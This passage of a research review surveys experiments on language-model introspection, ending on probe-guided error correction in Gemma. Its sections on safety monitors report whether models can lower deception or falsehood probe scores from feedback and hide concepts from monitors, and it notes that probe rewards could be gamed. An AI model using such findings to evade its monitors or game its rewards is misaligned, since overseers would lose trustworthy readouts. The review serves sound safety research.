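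Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen questions that resembled the detection question but whose correct answer was no. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself, which suggests a bias towards yes for that kind of prompt. Some layers showed a clear difference, but even there, at one setting, Qwen reported a feeling of having hands 29 per cent of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3 per cent of the time. It still answered yes more often to the detection question than to any of these, so it probably does detect injections to some extent.

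Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, but they weren't. Correct naming also fell sharply when the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, as the leakage explanation predicts. Detecting that something is unusual wouldn't be enough to predict a falsehood probe's score, which depends on what the activations represent.

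### Which representations a model can put into words

Later experiments on Claude suggest that whether a model can identify a concept depends on which part of its activations carries it. The Jacobian lens has one direction for each word it can show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the "J-space" as all the vectors that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The researchers split concept vectors like Lindsey's into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside typically held only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

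They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. While it processed the prompt, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. When they swapped only the J-space parts, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size, it did so in 5 per cent. Even that effect disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Some effect from the J-space was expected, because its directions were chosen for their effect on words, but the comparison also shows that the other 93 per cent or so of the representation contributes very little to what the model reports.

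The researchers also repeated the injection experiment, adding a word's direction only while Claude read the question. They wrote the start of Claude's answer, a claim that it had detected something, and Claude then named the injected concept in most trials. Leakage is a weaker explanation here, because the injection ended before the answer began and the word became likely only at the point in the answer where the concept would be named. But since the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this experiment tests only whether Claude can identify a concept.

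Information outside the J-space can still guide what a model does. Anthropic describes giving Claude a passage in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

A probe can read any direction, including those outside the J-space, so it could accurately detect something that affects the model's behaviour but that the model can't report. A model would probably gain the most from seeing this kind of readout, since it couldn't have predicted the score.

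Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In one test from the same paper, the researchers showed the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Researchers who want to compare a model's report with its readout should therefore take the readout before they ask the question.

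### Ratings checked against probes

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user, on everyday topics such as meal planning. The researchers built probes for four contrasts: sad and happy, bored and interested, distracted and focused, impulsive and planning. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for instance of how happy it was, and compared that rating with the probe's score on the reply before the question. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

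The numbers the model gave were nearly useless. On average it used between one and four different values for each contrast, and from the fourth turn on it gave the same focus rating in all 40 conversations. The probabilities it assigned to each possible number were more informative. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 10 per cent to 6, 60 per cent to 7 and 30 per cent to 8. Its answer will be 7, but the average weighted by probability is 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.2. A small shift in probability towards 8 would raise the average but leave the answer at 7.

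Martorell and Bianchi compared these averages with the probe scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order. The correlation was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. It was between −0.11 and 0.17 when random directions replaced the probes. A shared trend over the conversation can't explain the whole result, because three of the four correlations were already significant on the first turn. The match was closer for some contrasts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the results partly held up in models from other families.

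A correlation like this doesn't require privileged access. The probe scores the activations for a reply, and another model reading the same cheerful reply might also predict a high happiness score. Adding the probe's direction to the activations gave stronger evidence, because the ratings moved as the researchers expected while the conversations stayed the same. An outsider with only the text couldn't have predicted the change. This meets Lindsey's condition of causal dependence. But pushing the activations towards "happy" might just make high numbers more likely, the way an injection can make a model produce the word "love".

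### Readouts as teaching labels

Li and colleagues trained a model to report its own state, which none of these experiments did. They used existing descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features as the correct answers, and compared it with other models trained on the same task. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict where the feature would be active, then multiplied the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 100. On features held out of training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1, against 40.6 for Qwen3-8B and 39.5 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times larger. On ordinary activations, which mix many features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and the other two scored 21.1 and 12.6. It also needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, it reached 71 per cent of its final performance on a separate measure of how well its descriptions matched the existing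 ones, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent.

Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and slightly different training, did about as well, even though it is an outsider by the usual definition. Larger differences between models also mattered less when the researchers converted the activations. After they trained a conversion from the small Llama's activations to the large one's, the large model's score on ordinary activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a shared activation format rather than from information that only the model itself has access to.

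They also trained models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment. In one, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model had to predict the answer. In the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were entirely correct.

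| Experiment | Model under study | Llama predicts | Qwen predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Replaced activation | Qwen | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Removed hint | Llama | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Removed hint | Qwen | 14.6 | 62.7 |

For replaced activations, each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. For removed hints, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did. Li and colleagues point out that Llama still predicted itself better than it predicted Qwen, but Llama's answers may just be easier for it to predict, so this doesn't show that Llama knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't. Even for replaced activations, most of the success didn't depend on seeing the activation. Qwen still predicted 59.9 per cent of its own results correctly without it.

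This kind of training optimizes the model's report of its internal state, not the state itself. The loss compares the model's words with the label, so only words closer to the label lower it. If a feature for deception is active, the training favours describing it as deception but doesn't favour being less deceptive. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model under study is a fixed copy, so training can't change its activations.

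When the same weights produce both the behaviour and the report, the two are harder to separate. Li notes that training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour so much that the original labels no longer fit and researchers have to produce new ones. Such training can also improve behaviour. Anthropic trained a model only on what it would say if it were interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in the tasks, even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during the tasks.

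### Noisy labels and new activations

The labels in this kind of training often contain mistakes, because another language model usually writes them after looking at a few examples of text that activates a feature. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that a model trained on such labels can describe features better than the labels do. They froze the language model and trained only an adapter, a small function that transforms an activation before it is inserted into the prompt. The simplest version multiplies every activation by the same number and adds the same vector, which takes 4,097 trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

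Pepper and colleagues tested each description by having a model write text to match it and checking whether the text activated the feature. With Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter's descriptions worked 70 per cent of the time and the original labels 50 per cent. But the adapter had six attempts at each feature, so a fairer comparison is with the original label and five paraphrases of it, which together reached 60 per cent. In the clearest example, the original label, shared by fifty other features, was that the assistant should complete a code snippet. It worked 2 per cent of the time. The adapter's description, about event listeners and callback functions in code, worked every time.

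Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through scattered points, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. One label may be too vague and another wrong in an unrelated way, but training on thousands of them can average out the mistakes. Li and colleagues' trained model also scored slightly higher than its labels, at 45.1 against 43.3. When they examined 100 descriptions given the lowest grade for matching the label, they attributed only 27 per cent of the failures to the model. Most of the rest came from poor labels, inconsistent grading or features that were rarely active.

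Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the labels share. If the labelling model always described deception as role-play, a model trained on its labels would learn to do the same. Pepper and colleagues found that adapters pick up shared habits. One trained on labels in capital letters produced accurate descriptions in capital letters. In the comparison of adapter designs, the fixed vector, which is the same for every activation, accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement in the loss. It mostly supplies the general style of a label, while the activation supplies the meaning. A fluent description in the right style is therefore weak evidence that the model has read the activation correctly.

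The simplest adapters transferred best to new kinds of activation. Pepper and colleagues trained some adapters on vectors for Wikipedia topics, then tested them on features, which they had not seen in training. On one set of features, the simple adapter's descriptions worked 47 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent without an adapter. An adapter with 16.8 million trained parameters was better at naming Wikipedia topics, but its descriptions of the features worked only 32 per cent of the time, worse than with no adapter. Its extra parameters had apparently let it learn more of what was peculiar to its training data.

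The adapters' descriptions also included things that the model hadn't written. To complete a sentence about the city where the author of *The Republic* was born, a model has to connect the book to Plato and Plato to Athens. In 91 per cent of 500 such questions, at least one of the adapter's descriptions contained the missing name, such as Plato, compared with 56.4 per cent without training. But the researchers generated ten descriptions at every layer and token, and in questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4 per cent of the trained adapter's descriptions contained the name. The researchers knew which name to look for, whereas a developer checking for an unknown hidden thought would have to pick it out from many wrong descriptions.

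Injected concepts provide cleaner labels, since researchers know exactly what they added and where. Introspection fine-tuning adds a concept vector to one of several sentences and trains the model to identify which one. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised accuracy on the task from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. The model was also tested on a task outside the training, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so there is little sign that the model also learned to judge an injection's strength.

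## Can a model move its readout when shown the score?

A model can sometimes move its readout a long way by changing what it writes. When researchers fix the words, most models can't move it, and the few that succeeded moved it by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Three teams found this in successive experiments, the second and third each starting from a weakness in the previous one.

### Imitating a label

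Ji-An and colleagues tested whether a model could control its activations, using the same kind of labelled sentences as in their prediction test. After reading up to 256 of them, the model had to imitate one of the two labels. In the explicit control task, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen sentence, so the model could change only how it processed the sentence. In both tasks, they averaged the activations over the sentence and measured how far the average lay along the direction used to assign the labels. The model had one attempt and saw no score for it, so its only feedback came from the examples.

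A model might also respond to the digits themselves, for instance by treating 1 as the better label. Ji-An and colleagues therefore swapped the labels in half the runs, so 1 marked the moral sentences in some runs and the immoral ones in others.

They measured success with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread:

d = (mean reading for label 1 − mean reading for label 0) / standard deviation

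The standard deviation here is the typical spread of readings within each condition. If the means are 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 4, d is 0.5, and the two sets of readings overlap a great deal. If both sets follow a bell curve, a reading from the higher set is above one from the lower set about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The effect grew as the model saw more examples. It was largest for the morality direction, and larger for the principal components that explain most of the variation than for the minor ones. It was also generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models, and it was larger in the Llama 3 models than in the Qwen 2.5 models. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push the morality reading beyond the range that sentences normally produce. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the pattern was similar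 but the effects were much smaller, and close to zero in the earliest layers.

Control wasn't very precise. Ji-An and colleagues divided each instruction's effect on its target by its average effect on all the components they measured. The ratio was above 1 for targets up to the 32nd component, but below 1 for the 128th and 512th, so an instruction aimed at a minor component typically moved other directions more than its target. Even for the major components, examples labelled by some other direction usually worked better than examples labelled by the component itself. Monkeys had similar trouble with cursor mappings that didn't follow the existing patterns of activity in their neurons.

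### Fifty turns with one sentence

Aoki and colleagues object that a model can do the explicit task without access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe kind acts, a model can raise the morality reading just by writing about helping a stranger.

They extend the objection to the implicit task. After reading the examples, the model may plan a sentence about a kind act, and traces of the plan may remain in its activations when the researchers substitute a different sentence. This is plausible, but the plan would still be an internal change that the substituted words did not produce. Aoki and colleagues say that control requires the model to use information about its own activations, and whether the change counts as control depends on whether they are right.

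Each 50-turn session in the paper's own experiment contained no labelled examples, only the fixed sentence and a score after each repetition. The experiment used about 250 sentences from each of three datasets, with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths in two Llama and two Qwen models. A model can process identical words differently from one turn to the next because attention brings in the earlier turns, including the scores.

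Each session had three versions. In the sentiment sessions, for example, the first version gave higher scores for more positive activations. The second gave 100 minus that score, so the model needed more negative activations to score well. The third gave random numbers. If the model could control the reading, the readings in the first two versions should diverge. Aoki and colleagues compared them after the last turn, using both the probe and the model's own judgement of whether the sentence was positive or negative. They collected that judgement without adding the question to the session.

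There were 120 tests, one for each combination of three datasets, four models, five depths and two measures. After correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. Sentiment accounted for 24 of these and truth for only 8. By model, Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45. Every effect was below 0.5, measured by Cohen's d for the probe readings and Cohen's h (a similar measure for proportions) for the model's judgements.

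The count of 45 probably makes control look more reliable than it was, because the tests were one-sided, measuring movement in only one direction. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on probe readings, the p-value was above 0.99, which means the reading moved clearly the wrong way. Real feedback evidently changed the activations in many settings, but often did not raise the score.

At the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session in all three versions, including the one with random scores. Someone who had run only the first version might have concluded that the model had learned to raise its score.

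The experiment also can't rule out that the sentiment readings changed because of the model's reaction to the score. A high score is good news, and a model that has just read good news may process the next sentence more positively. If a sentence's reading is already above 50, the first version shows the model a high score and the second a low one. The readings in the two versions could then move apart even if the model hadn't learned to control them.

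Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control over their readouts. They designed the task so that success would be good evidence of control, but a model could have the ability and still fail, for example because it never worked out what the score measured.

### Another model writes the sentences

Aoki and colleagues had shown that models do poorly when they can't choose their text, but that doesn't prove that choosing the text explains the earlier success. Baldelli and colleagues tested that explanation directly by letting a second model write the sentences.

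When an outsider writes the sentences, the model can't use privileged access to choose them. The outsider can still learn from past scores, and the model can still change how it processes each sentence. So if privileged access helps, a model should be able to move its own readout more than an equally skilled outsider can.

Five open models took part, and each wrote sentences to be run through itself and through the other four. Each session began with a fixed opening sentence and its score. The writer then wrote a new sentence of 10 to 20 words on each turn up to the twentieth. The researchers ran every sentence through the model under study and gave the writer a score computed from that model's activations.

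The 42 readouts fall into four groups, and only the first has an obvious link to the words:

- Six were probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, each at two depths.
- Twelve were random directions among the principal components ranked from the 20th to about the 3,000th. From many candidates, the researchers kept those that were hardest to predict from simple facts such as sentence length.
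- Twelve came from the part of the activations that a separate language model, which turns sentences into vectors, could not reconstruct from the words.
- Twelve measured how the activations change from token to token, for instance how sharply their path bends.

The researchers rescaled each readout so that a typical sentence scored 50 and all but the most extreme 2 per cent of sentences fell within a 100-point range.

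Every session with real scores had a matching one with random scores between 0 and 100. This removed changes that came from the instructions or from the conversation getting longer. But real and random scores also differ in other ways. Real scores on successive turns resemble each other, for example, while random ones jump around, and that alone might shift a readout. The researchers therefore ran every session once with an instruction to maximise the score and once with an instruction to minimise it, and took the difference:

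control = (real − random, when maximising) − (real − random, when minimising)

Suppose the readout is 5 points higher with real scores than with random ones when the model tries to maximise it, and 3 points higher when the model tries to minimise it. The 3-point increase appears under both instructions, so it can't come from following them, and only the remaining 2 points measure the model's control.

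Random scores differ from the usual sham feedback in human studies, which replays another person's recording. If a model that always picks the most likely next token were shown its own earlier scores, it would repeat the earlier session exactly. Baldelli and colleagues could have used scores from a session with a different sentence, but the choice of sentence would have been arbitrary. They acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently depending on its goal, so they trust only effects that last over many turns and remain when they average over readouts.

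By turn 20, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts 24 points in the instructed direction, relative to the sessions with random scores. Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11 points, and the other three models stayed within a point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts by similar amounts.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated how skilled each writer was and how easily each model's readouts moved, using only the sessions in which one model wrote for another. The prediction for a model writing for itself was then

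predicted effect = overall average + writer's skill + ease of moving the readouts

In a made-up example, the average movement is 4 points, a model does 7 points better than average as a writer, and its own readouts move 1 point less than average. The prediction for that model on its own readouts is 10 points (4 + 7 − 1). If it moved them by 11, only the extra 1 point could come from privileged access. In the experiment, no model did significantly better on itself than predicted. The test could have missed a small advantage because it had only five writers. The researchers also treated negative predictions as zero, which could only make an advantage look smaller.

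The sessions also limit how much of the movement in the readouts a change in processing can explain. Gemma's and Qwen's readouts didn't move when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B wrote the sentences. If Gemma and Qwen had been changing how they processed the sentences, their readouts should have moved regardless of which model wrote them.

So the writers had mostly learned which sentences scored well, even though the researchers had chosen readouts that were hard to guess from the text. A developer who shows a model its scores probably can't rely on choosing an obscure direction to keep the model from changing them.

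### Small effects with fixed text

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, so that a model could succeed only by changing how it processed the sentence. They inserted the sentence into the model's reply on each of 30 turns, and the model generated nothing itself. They tested ten models of 9 to 32 billion parameters on 40 sentences and the same 42 readouts.

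Seven models showed no control, with scores that differed by at most 0.2 points between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it. The other three moved their readouts slightly in the instructed direction. Qwen3.5-27B produced the largest difference, at 1.8 points, while Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The difference appeared within a few turns and lasted in the two Qwen models, but appeared only near the end in Gemma.

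These effects are tiny but are better evidence of control than Aoki and colleagues' 45 significant tests. A reaction to good news, for example, might affect a sentiment probe, but only two of the 42 readouts measured sentiment. In the two Qwen models, most of the effect appeared two-thirds of the way up the layers and very little appeared a third of the way up, which fits the stronger control that Ji-An and colleagues found in deeper layers. Nobody has yet traced how a number in the conversation changes the processing of the sentence that follows.

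The two fixed-sentence experiments gave consistent results for Qwen3-32B, the only model tested in both. It produced few significant results in the first and no effect in the second. Qwen3-8B had the largest number of significant results in the first experiment but was not among the ten models in the second, so its apparent control has not been tested under the stricter comparison.

### Scores from safety monitors

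A readout with no clear meaning is a good test of control, but developers care more about monitors. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-sentence experiment with monitors for falsehood, deception, negative sentiment, negative emotion, immoral actions and formal style. They used eight models, 20-turn sessions, and sentences that the monitors already flagged. The monitors' AUC ranged from 0.71 for deception to 0.97.

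No model learned to lower the monitors' scores on average. Only Qwen3.5-27B had higher scores when told to raise them than when told to lower them, by about one point, and its scores rose under both instructions relative to the random-score sessions. Three other models' scores moved in the wrong direction by up to a point.

The researchers also let the models reason in writing before each repetition of the sentence, over ten turns. The results became much noisier, and no model showed lasting control. Qwen3.5-27B was ahead by up to 5 points in turns 2 to 5, but from turn 7 its scores moved in the wrong direction. The same model did show a lasting effect with the falsehood monitor alone and no explanation of the score. This is weak evidence, because it was one of many combinations and others moved the wrong way.

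### Telling the model how the score works

Models might fail to move the score because they don't know what it means. To test this, Aoki and colleagues repeated their experiment and told the models that the score came from a probe on their internal activations, but not which concept it detected. The number of significant results fell from 45 to 38 out of 120, and the effects stayed small.

Baldelli and colleagues gave models fuller explanations that described each readout and, for the monitors, named the concept. With the 42 readouts, this made no difference to the two Qwen models that had shown control. Gemma-4-31B showed its small effect at the final turn only when it had the explanation. With the monitors, models did worse when they had the explanation, often raising the score when they tried to lower it. Merely mentioning a concept such as deception can't account for this, because the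 sessions with random scores included the same explanation. The explanations for the monitors also included advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing what the score meant.

The monitor scores drifted over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The score for an unchanged sentence moved by tens of points, far more than any control effect in the experiment. Baldelli and colleagues could subtract the drift because they ran each session under both instructions. Without such a comparison, a developer could easily mistake the drift for a response to the feedback. Fitting a probe on similar conversations may not prevent the problem. Aoki and colleagues fitted theirs on 50-turn sessions of repeated text with random scores, and their sentiment readings still rose.

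### Control on instruction, without feedback

Models change their activations much more readily when someone tells them what to think about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. In every model tested, the word's direction was more active when the model was told to think about the word. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats the experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters and reports the same effect in all of them.

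Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models, the largest with 744 billion parameters. They measured six abilities:

- raising a concept above its usual level,
- pushing it below that level,
- setting it to one of four strengths,
- placing it in a chosen part of the sentence,
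- keeping it active on every type of word,
- confining it to a chosen layer.

For the first, they divided the average rise in the reading by how much the reading normally varied between sentences. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.96 on this measure and GPT-OSS-20B only 0.83. These scores are on a different scale from effects below 0.5, so the two can't be compared directly. Sentences unrelated to bread hardly vary along the "bread" direction, so even a modest rise equals many standard deviations.

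Most models could also put the four strengths in roughly the right order. They controlled position less precisely, and did best when told to think of the concept at the end of the sentence. None could confine the concept to a chosen layer. They could usually bring a concept back down to the level it had when nobody mentioned it, but rarely far below. This may help explain why Baldelli and colleagues found no model that learned to lower a monitor's score. The sentences in that study already had high scores because of their content, so a model would have had to push the reading below the level the words normally produce.

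The benchmark combines the six results into a score from 0 (chance) to 1 (full control). Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 0.538, and the lowest score was 0.059. The combined score is a geometric mean, so strength in one ability can't fully offset weakness in another. A model that got full marks on four abilities but performed at chance on the other two, choosing a layer and pushing a concept below its usual level, would score about 0.59. Llama's score is close to the maximum for a model without those two abilities.

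Six of the models also took part in the fixed-sentence experiment with the 42 readouts. The table compares their results.

| Model | Control on instruction (0 to 1), Kowalski and colleagues | Control from scores (points), Baldelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.456 | at most 0.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.402 | at most 0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.249 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.175 | at most 0.2 |
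| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.136 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.072 | at most 0.2 |

The models that did best with plain instructions were not the ones that responded to scores. Following an instruction to think about bread and using a score to work out what to change may therefore be largely separate abilities, though six models are too few to establish a pattern.

A model may be able to follow such an instruction without knowing anything about its own activations. Lindsey suggested that the instruction might mark some tokens as worth attending to, so that attention carries the concept into the copied sentence. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* favours this explanation because the effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters and does not clearly grow with model size. The ability also develops without training aimed at it. Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models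 through training and found that the models' scores rose from 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end.

A low reading for a concept doesn't mean the model has stopped representing it. To obey an instruction not to think about bread, a model plausibly has to keep track of what to avoid, and it may do so along a different direction from the one being measured. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressed concepts are easier to recover from activations than concepts the prompt never mentioned, even when the prompt described the suppressed concept without naming it. However, Kowalski and colleagues found that most models could return a concept to its usual level, so whether a suppressed concept remains detectable may depend on how researchers look for it.

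Copying a sentence leaves a model with plenty of spare capacity, so Kowalski and colleagues also had Gemma-3-27B think about a concept while solving algebra problems of increasing difficulty. Its accuracy fell from 96 per cent on the easiest problems to 11 per cent on the hardest. The concept stayed more active than usual, though less clearly so on the hardest problems, and thinking about it didn't make the answers worse. In the copying task, models could sometimes hide a harmless concept from several kinds of monitor, but *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found that instructions didn't lower a deception probe's score in two Qwen models.

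### Larger models and longer practice

The three feedback experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the one with the strictest comparison stopped at 32 billion. Their results can't easily be extended to frontier models because the evidence on size is inconsistent. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models. Kowalski and colleagues found no link with size, and newer models scored lower within most model families. Among Claude models, the gap between thinking and not thinking about a word was larger in the earlier, less capable ones.

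A smaller gap does not necessarily mean less control. In the more recent Claude models, the concept faded by the last layer, so it was active in the middle of the network without pushing the model towards saying the word. Claude can also keep useful information active in this way. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cited by Baldelli and colleagues, the model was asked to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and its activations represented the correct number. These experiments used plain instructions, so it is still unknown whether a frontier model could use a score to learn control over a readout that nobody had named.

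The sessions were also short. Models saw 10 to 50 scores with their weights fixed, whereas people in decoded neurofeedback practised for days while their brains changed. A model that received a score at every step of a long task might see hundreds, which would give it more chances to find a pattern but also bring more drift.

Outside the laboratory, a model would rarely have to repeat a fixed sentence. It could change its score by changing what it writes, which produced the largest effects in these experiments. Ji-An and colleagues expect control in practice to fall between the levels seen in their two tasks, probably closer to the task in which the model writes its own text. A deployed model has many sentences to choose from, but if someone is also checking its output, it can't choose them only for their effect on the score.

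## Does a warning from its own probe help a model correct errors?

A warning can help a model correct itself, but part of the improvement in these experiments probably comes from asking the model to look again and has little to do with what the probe detected. In the most detailed experiment, false claims fell by 58 per cent, and corrections account for less than a quarter of that drop.

To correct an error, a model has to write different text, so its weak control over fixed sentences matters less here. What the developers tell the model matters more. They can show it the probe's score, as Aoki and colleagues did. They can tell it which claim the probe flagged, which directs it to a particular sentence but leaves out how strong the evidence is. Or they can withhold the readout and ask for a second attempt whenever the score passes a threshold. The model then receives only a request for another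 answer, which it may treat as a hint that the first was wrong.

None of the correction experiments below showed the model a number, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can use a score. They also need a control for the effect of asking for a second attempt. Any improvement on that attempt might have been just as large if the researchers had picked the answers to query at random.

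### How Gemma receives a warning

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire asked Gemma-3-12B for long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography, and encouraged it to include specific facts. A typical answer contained about 64 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, classified 17 or 18 of them as false.

As Gemma writes, one probe marks where each claim begins and ends. A second probe reads the activations across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation and gives Gemma the question, the answer so far and the flagged claim. The prompt attributes the answer to a student and the flag to "another grader". It doesn't mention a score, a probe or activations, so it gives no sign that the warning came from Gemma's own internals.

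Gemma then chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short continuation to match. If it corrects or retracts, the system inserts the continuation into the original answer right after the claim, and Gemma continues from there. The reader still sees the false claim, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and the revision.

In one answer, Gemma cited a 1984 book called *Machine Learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In its revision, Gemma said there was no such book and that Valiant had published the work in research papers. Gemini graded this as a successful correction. In another answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then said it wasn't aware of a blocked deal in that year, which counts as a good retraction because the real decision came in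 2019. Some revisions replace one error with another. Gemma invented the title of a memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, then withdrew it but added that Maron had never published a book, although he has published several.

### Training Gemma to use the warning

Without training, Gemma handled warnings badly. Prasad and colleagues warned it about 1.14 million of its claims that Gemini had judged false. It maintained 39 per cent of them, tried to correct 48 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the attempted corrections produced a correct claim. Retractions, which don't require supplying the right answer, went better, and 69 per cent of them withdrew the part that was wrong.

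Gemini had graded these revisions, and the researchers trained two more probes on its grades, one to predict the grade of a correction and the other to predict the grade of a retraction. The probes ran on the frozen copy of Gemma, and their predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each of 360 training steps, the model wrote 32 revisions for each of about 1,000 flagged claims.

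The reward combined the probe score with a check of each revision's wording by the untrained Gemma, and a vague revision earned nothing. A correction could earn up to 0.95 and a retraction only 0.65, because otherwise the model might have chosen retraction as the easier option. The researchers also adjusted the retraction reward during training to keep the mix near 60 corrections to 40 retractions. Maintaining a claim earned nothing, even when the claim was true.

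The researchers estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini to check every revision with web search would have cost at least $344,000. They also tried cheaper methods. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written ratings of its revisions as the reward, and the model made more false claims after training than before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the two grading probes worked better, but in the one run they evaluated, it did not reduce false claims in answers without warnings.

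A model trained this way could learn to write revisions that score well on the probes without being correct. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, because Gemini's grades also improved. When the model had one attempt at each correctly flagged claim, the share it corrected rose from 4 to about 17 per cent, and the share it properly retracted rose from 13 to 36 per cent. Gemini's grades are not fully independent evidence, because the probes were trained on earlier grades that Gemini gave under the same instructions, so any consistent mistake by Gemini would appear in both. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this problem.

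### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The complete system, which combines the trained model, warnings and inserted revisions, made 58 per cent fewer false claims per answer than the original Gemma. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts and report the number of false claims at each stage, averaged over three runs.

The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8, or 10 per cent fewer, when nothing was inserted into its answers. Training had rewarded only the revisions, so some of what the model learned about revising carried over to its first drafts.

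When the system inserted the revisions as the model wrote, the number fell to 9.6. This drop accounts for 35 percentage points, the largest of the three parts. The model made fewer false claims in the first place once its own answer contained a few corrections and retractions. The drop does not count any claims as repaired.

The last part comes from errors that the revisions fixed. Of the 9.6 false claims per answer, the model corrected or retracted about 3.1. It also changed or withdrew about 0.9 true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake, which the calculation counts as new errors. The net gain is 2.2 claims, or 13 points, leaving 7.4 false claims.

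(17.5 − 7.4) / 17.5 ≈ 0.58

The 35 points are harder to interpret than the rest. The answers still contained 59 claims, compared with 64 originally, and the false share fell from 28 to 16 per cent, so the 35 points aren't simply the result of saying less. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the inserted revisions change what the model is likely to write in the rest of the answer. A model that has just written "I'm not familiar with that paper" may keep writing as a careful author would and avoid inventing another reference.

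If so, the probe may not have needed to be accurate. Inserting revisions after randomly chosen claims, or telling the model at the start to be cautious, might also have made it more careful. None of the set-ups in the paper's full results flags claims at random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 35 points depends on the probe finding the right claims. The paper also doesn't rate the quality of the answers with inserted revisions. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time, but those answers had no inserted revisions. In about 3 per cent of the answers that did, a revision derailed the text, for example by leading the model to retract everything it wrote afterwards.

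### What happens to 100 false claims

Suppose the complete system writes answers containing 100 false claims. The probe's recall is 56 per cent, so it flags 56 of them and misses 44. Its precision is 85 per cent, so it also flags about 10 true claims. Of the 56 correct flags, 22 per cent lead to a successful correction and 36 per cent to a proper retraction:

56 × 0.22 ≈ 12 corrected

56 × 0.36 ≈ 20 retracted

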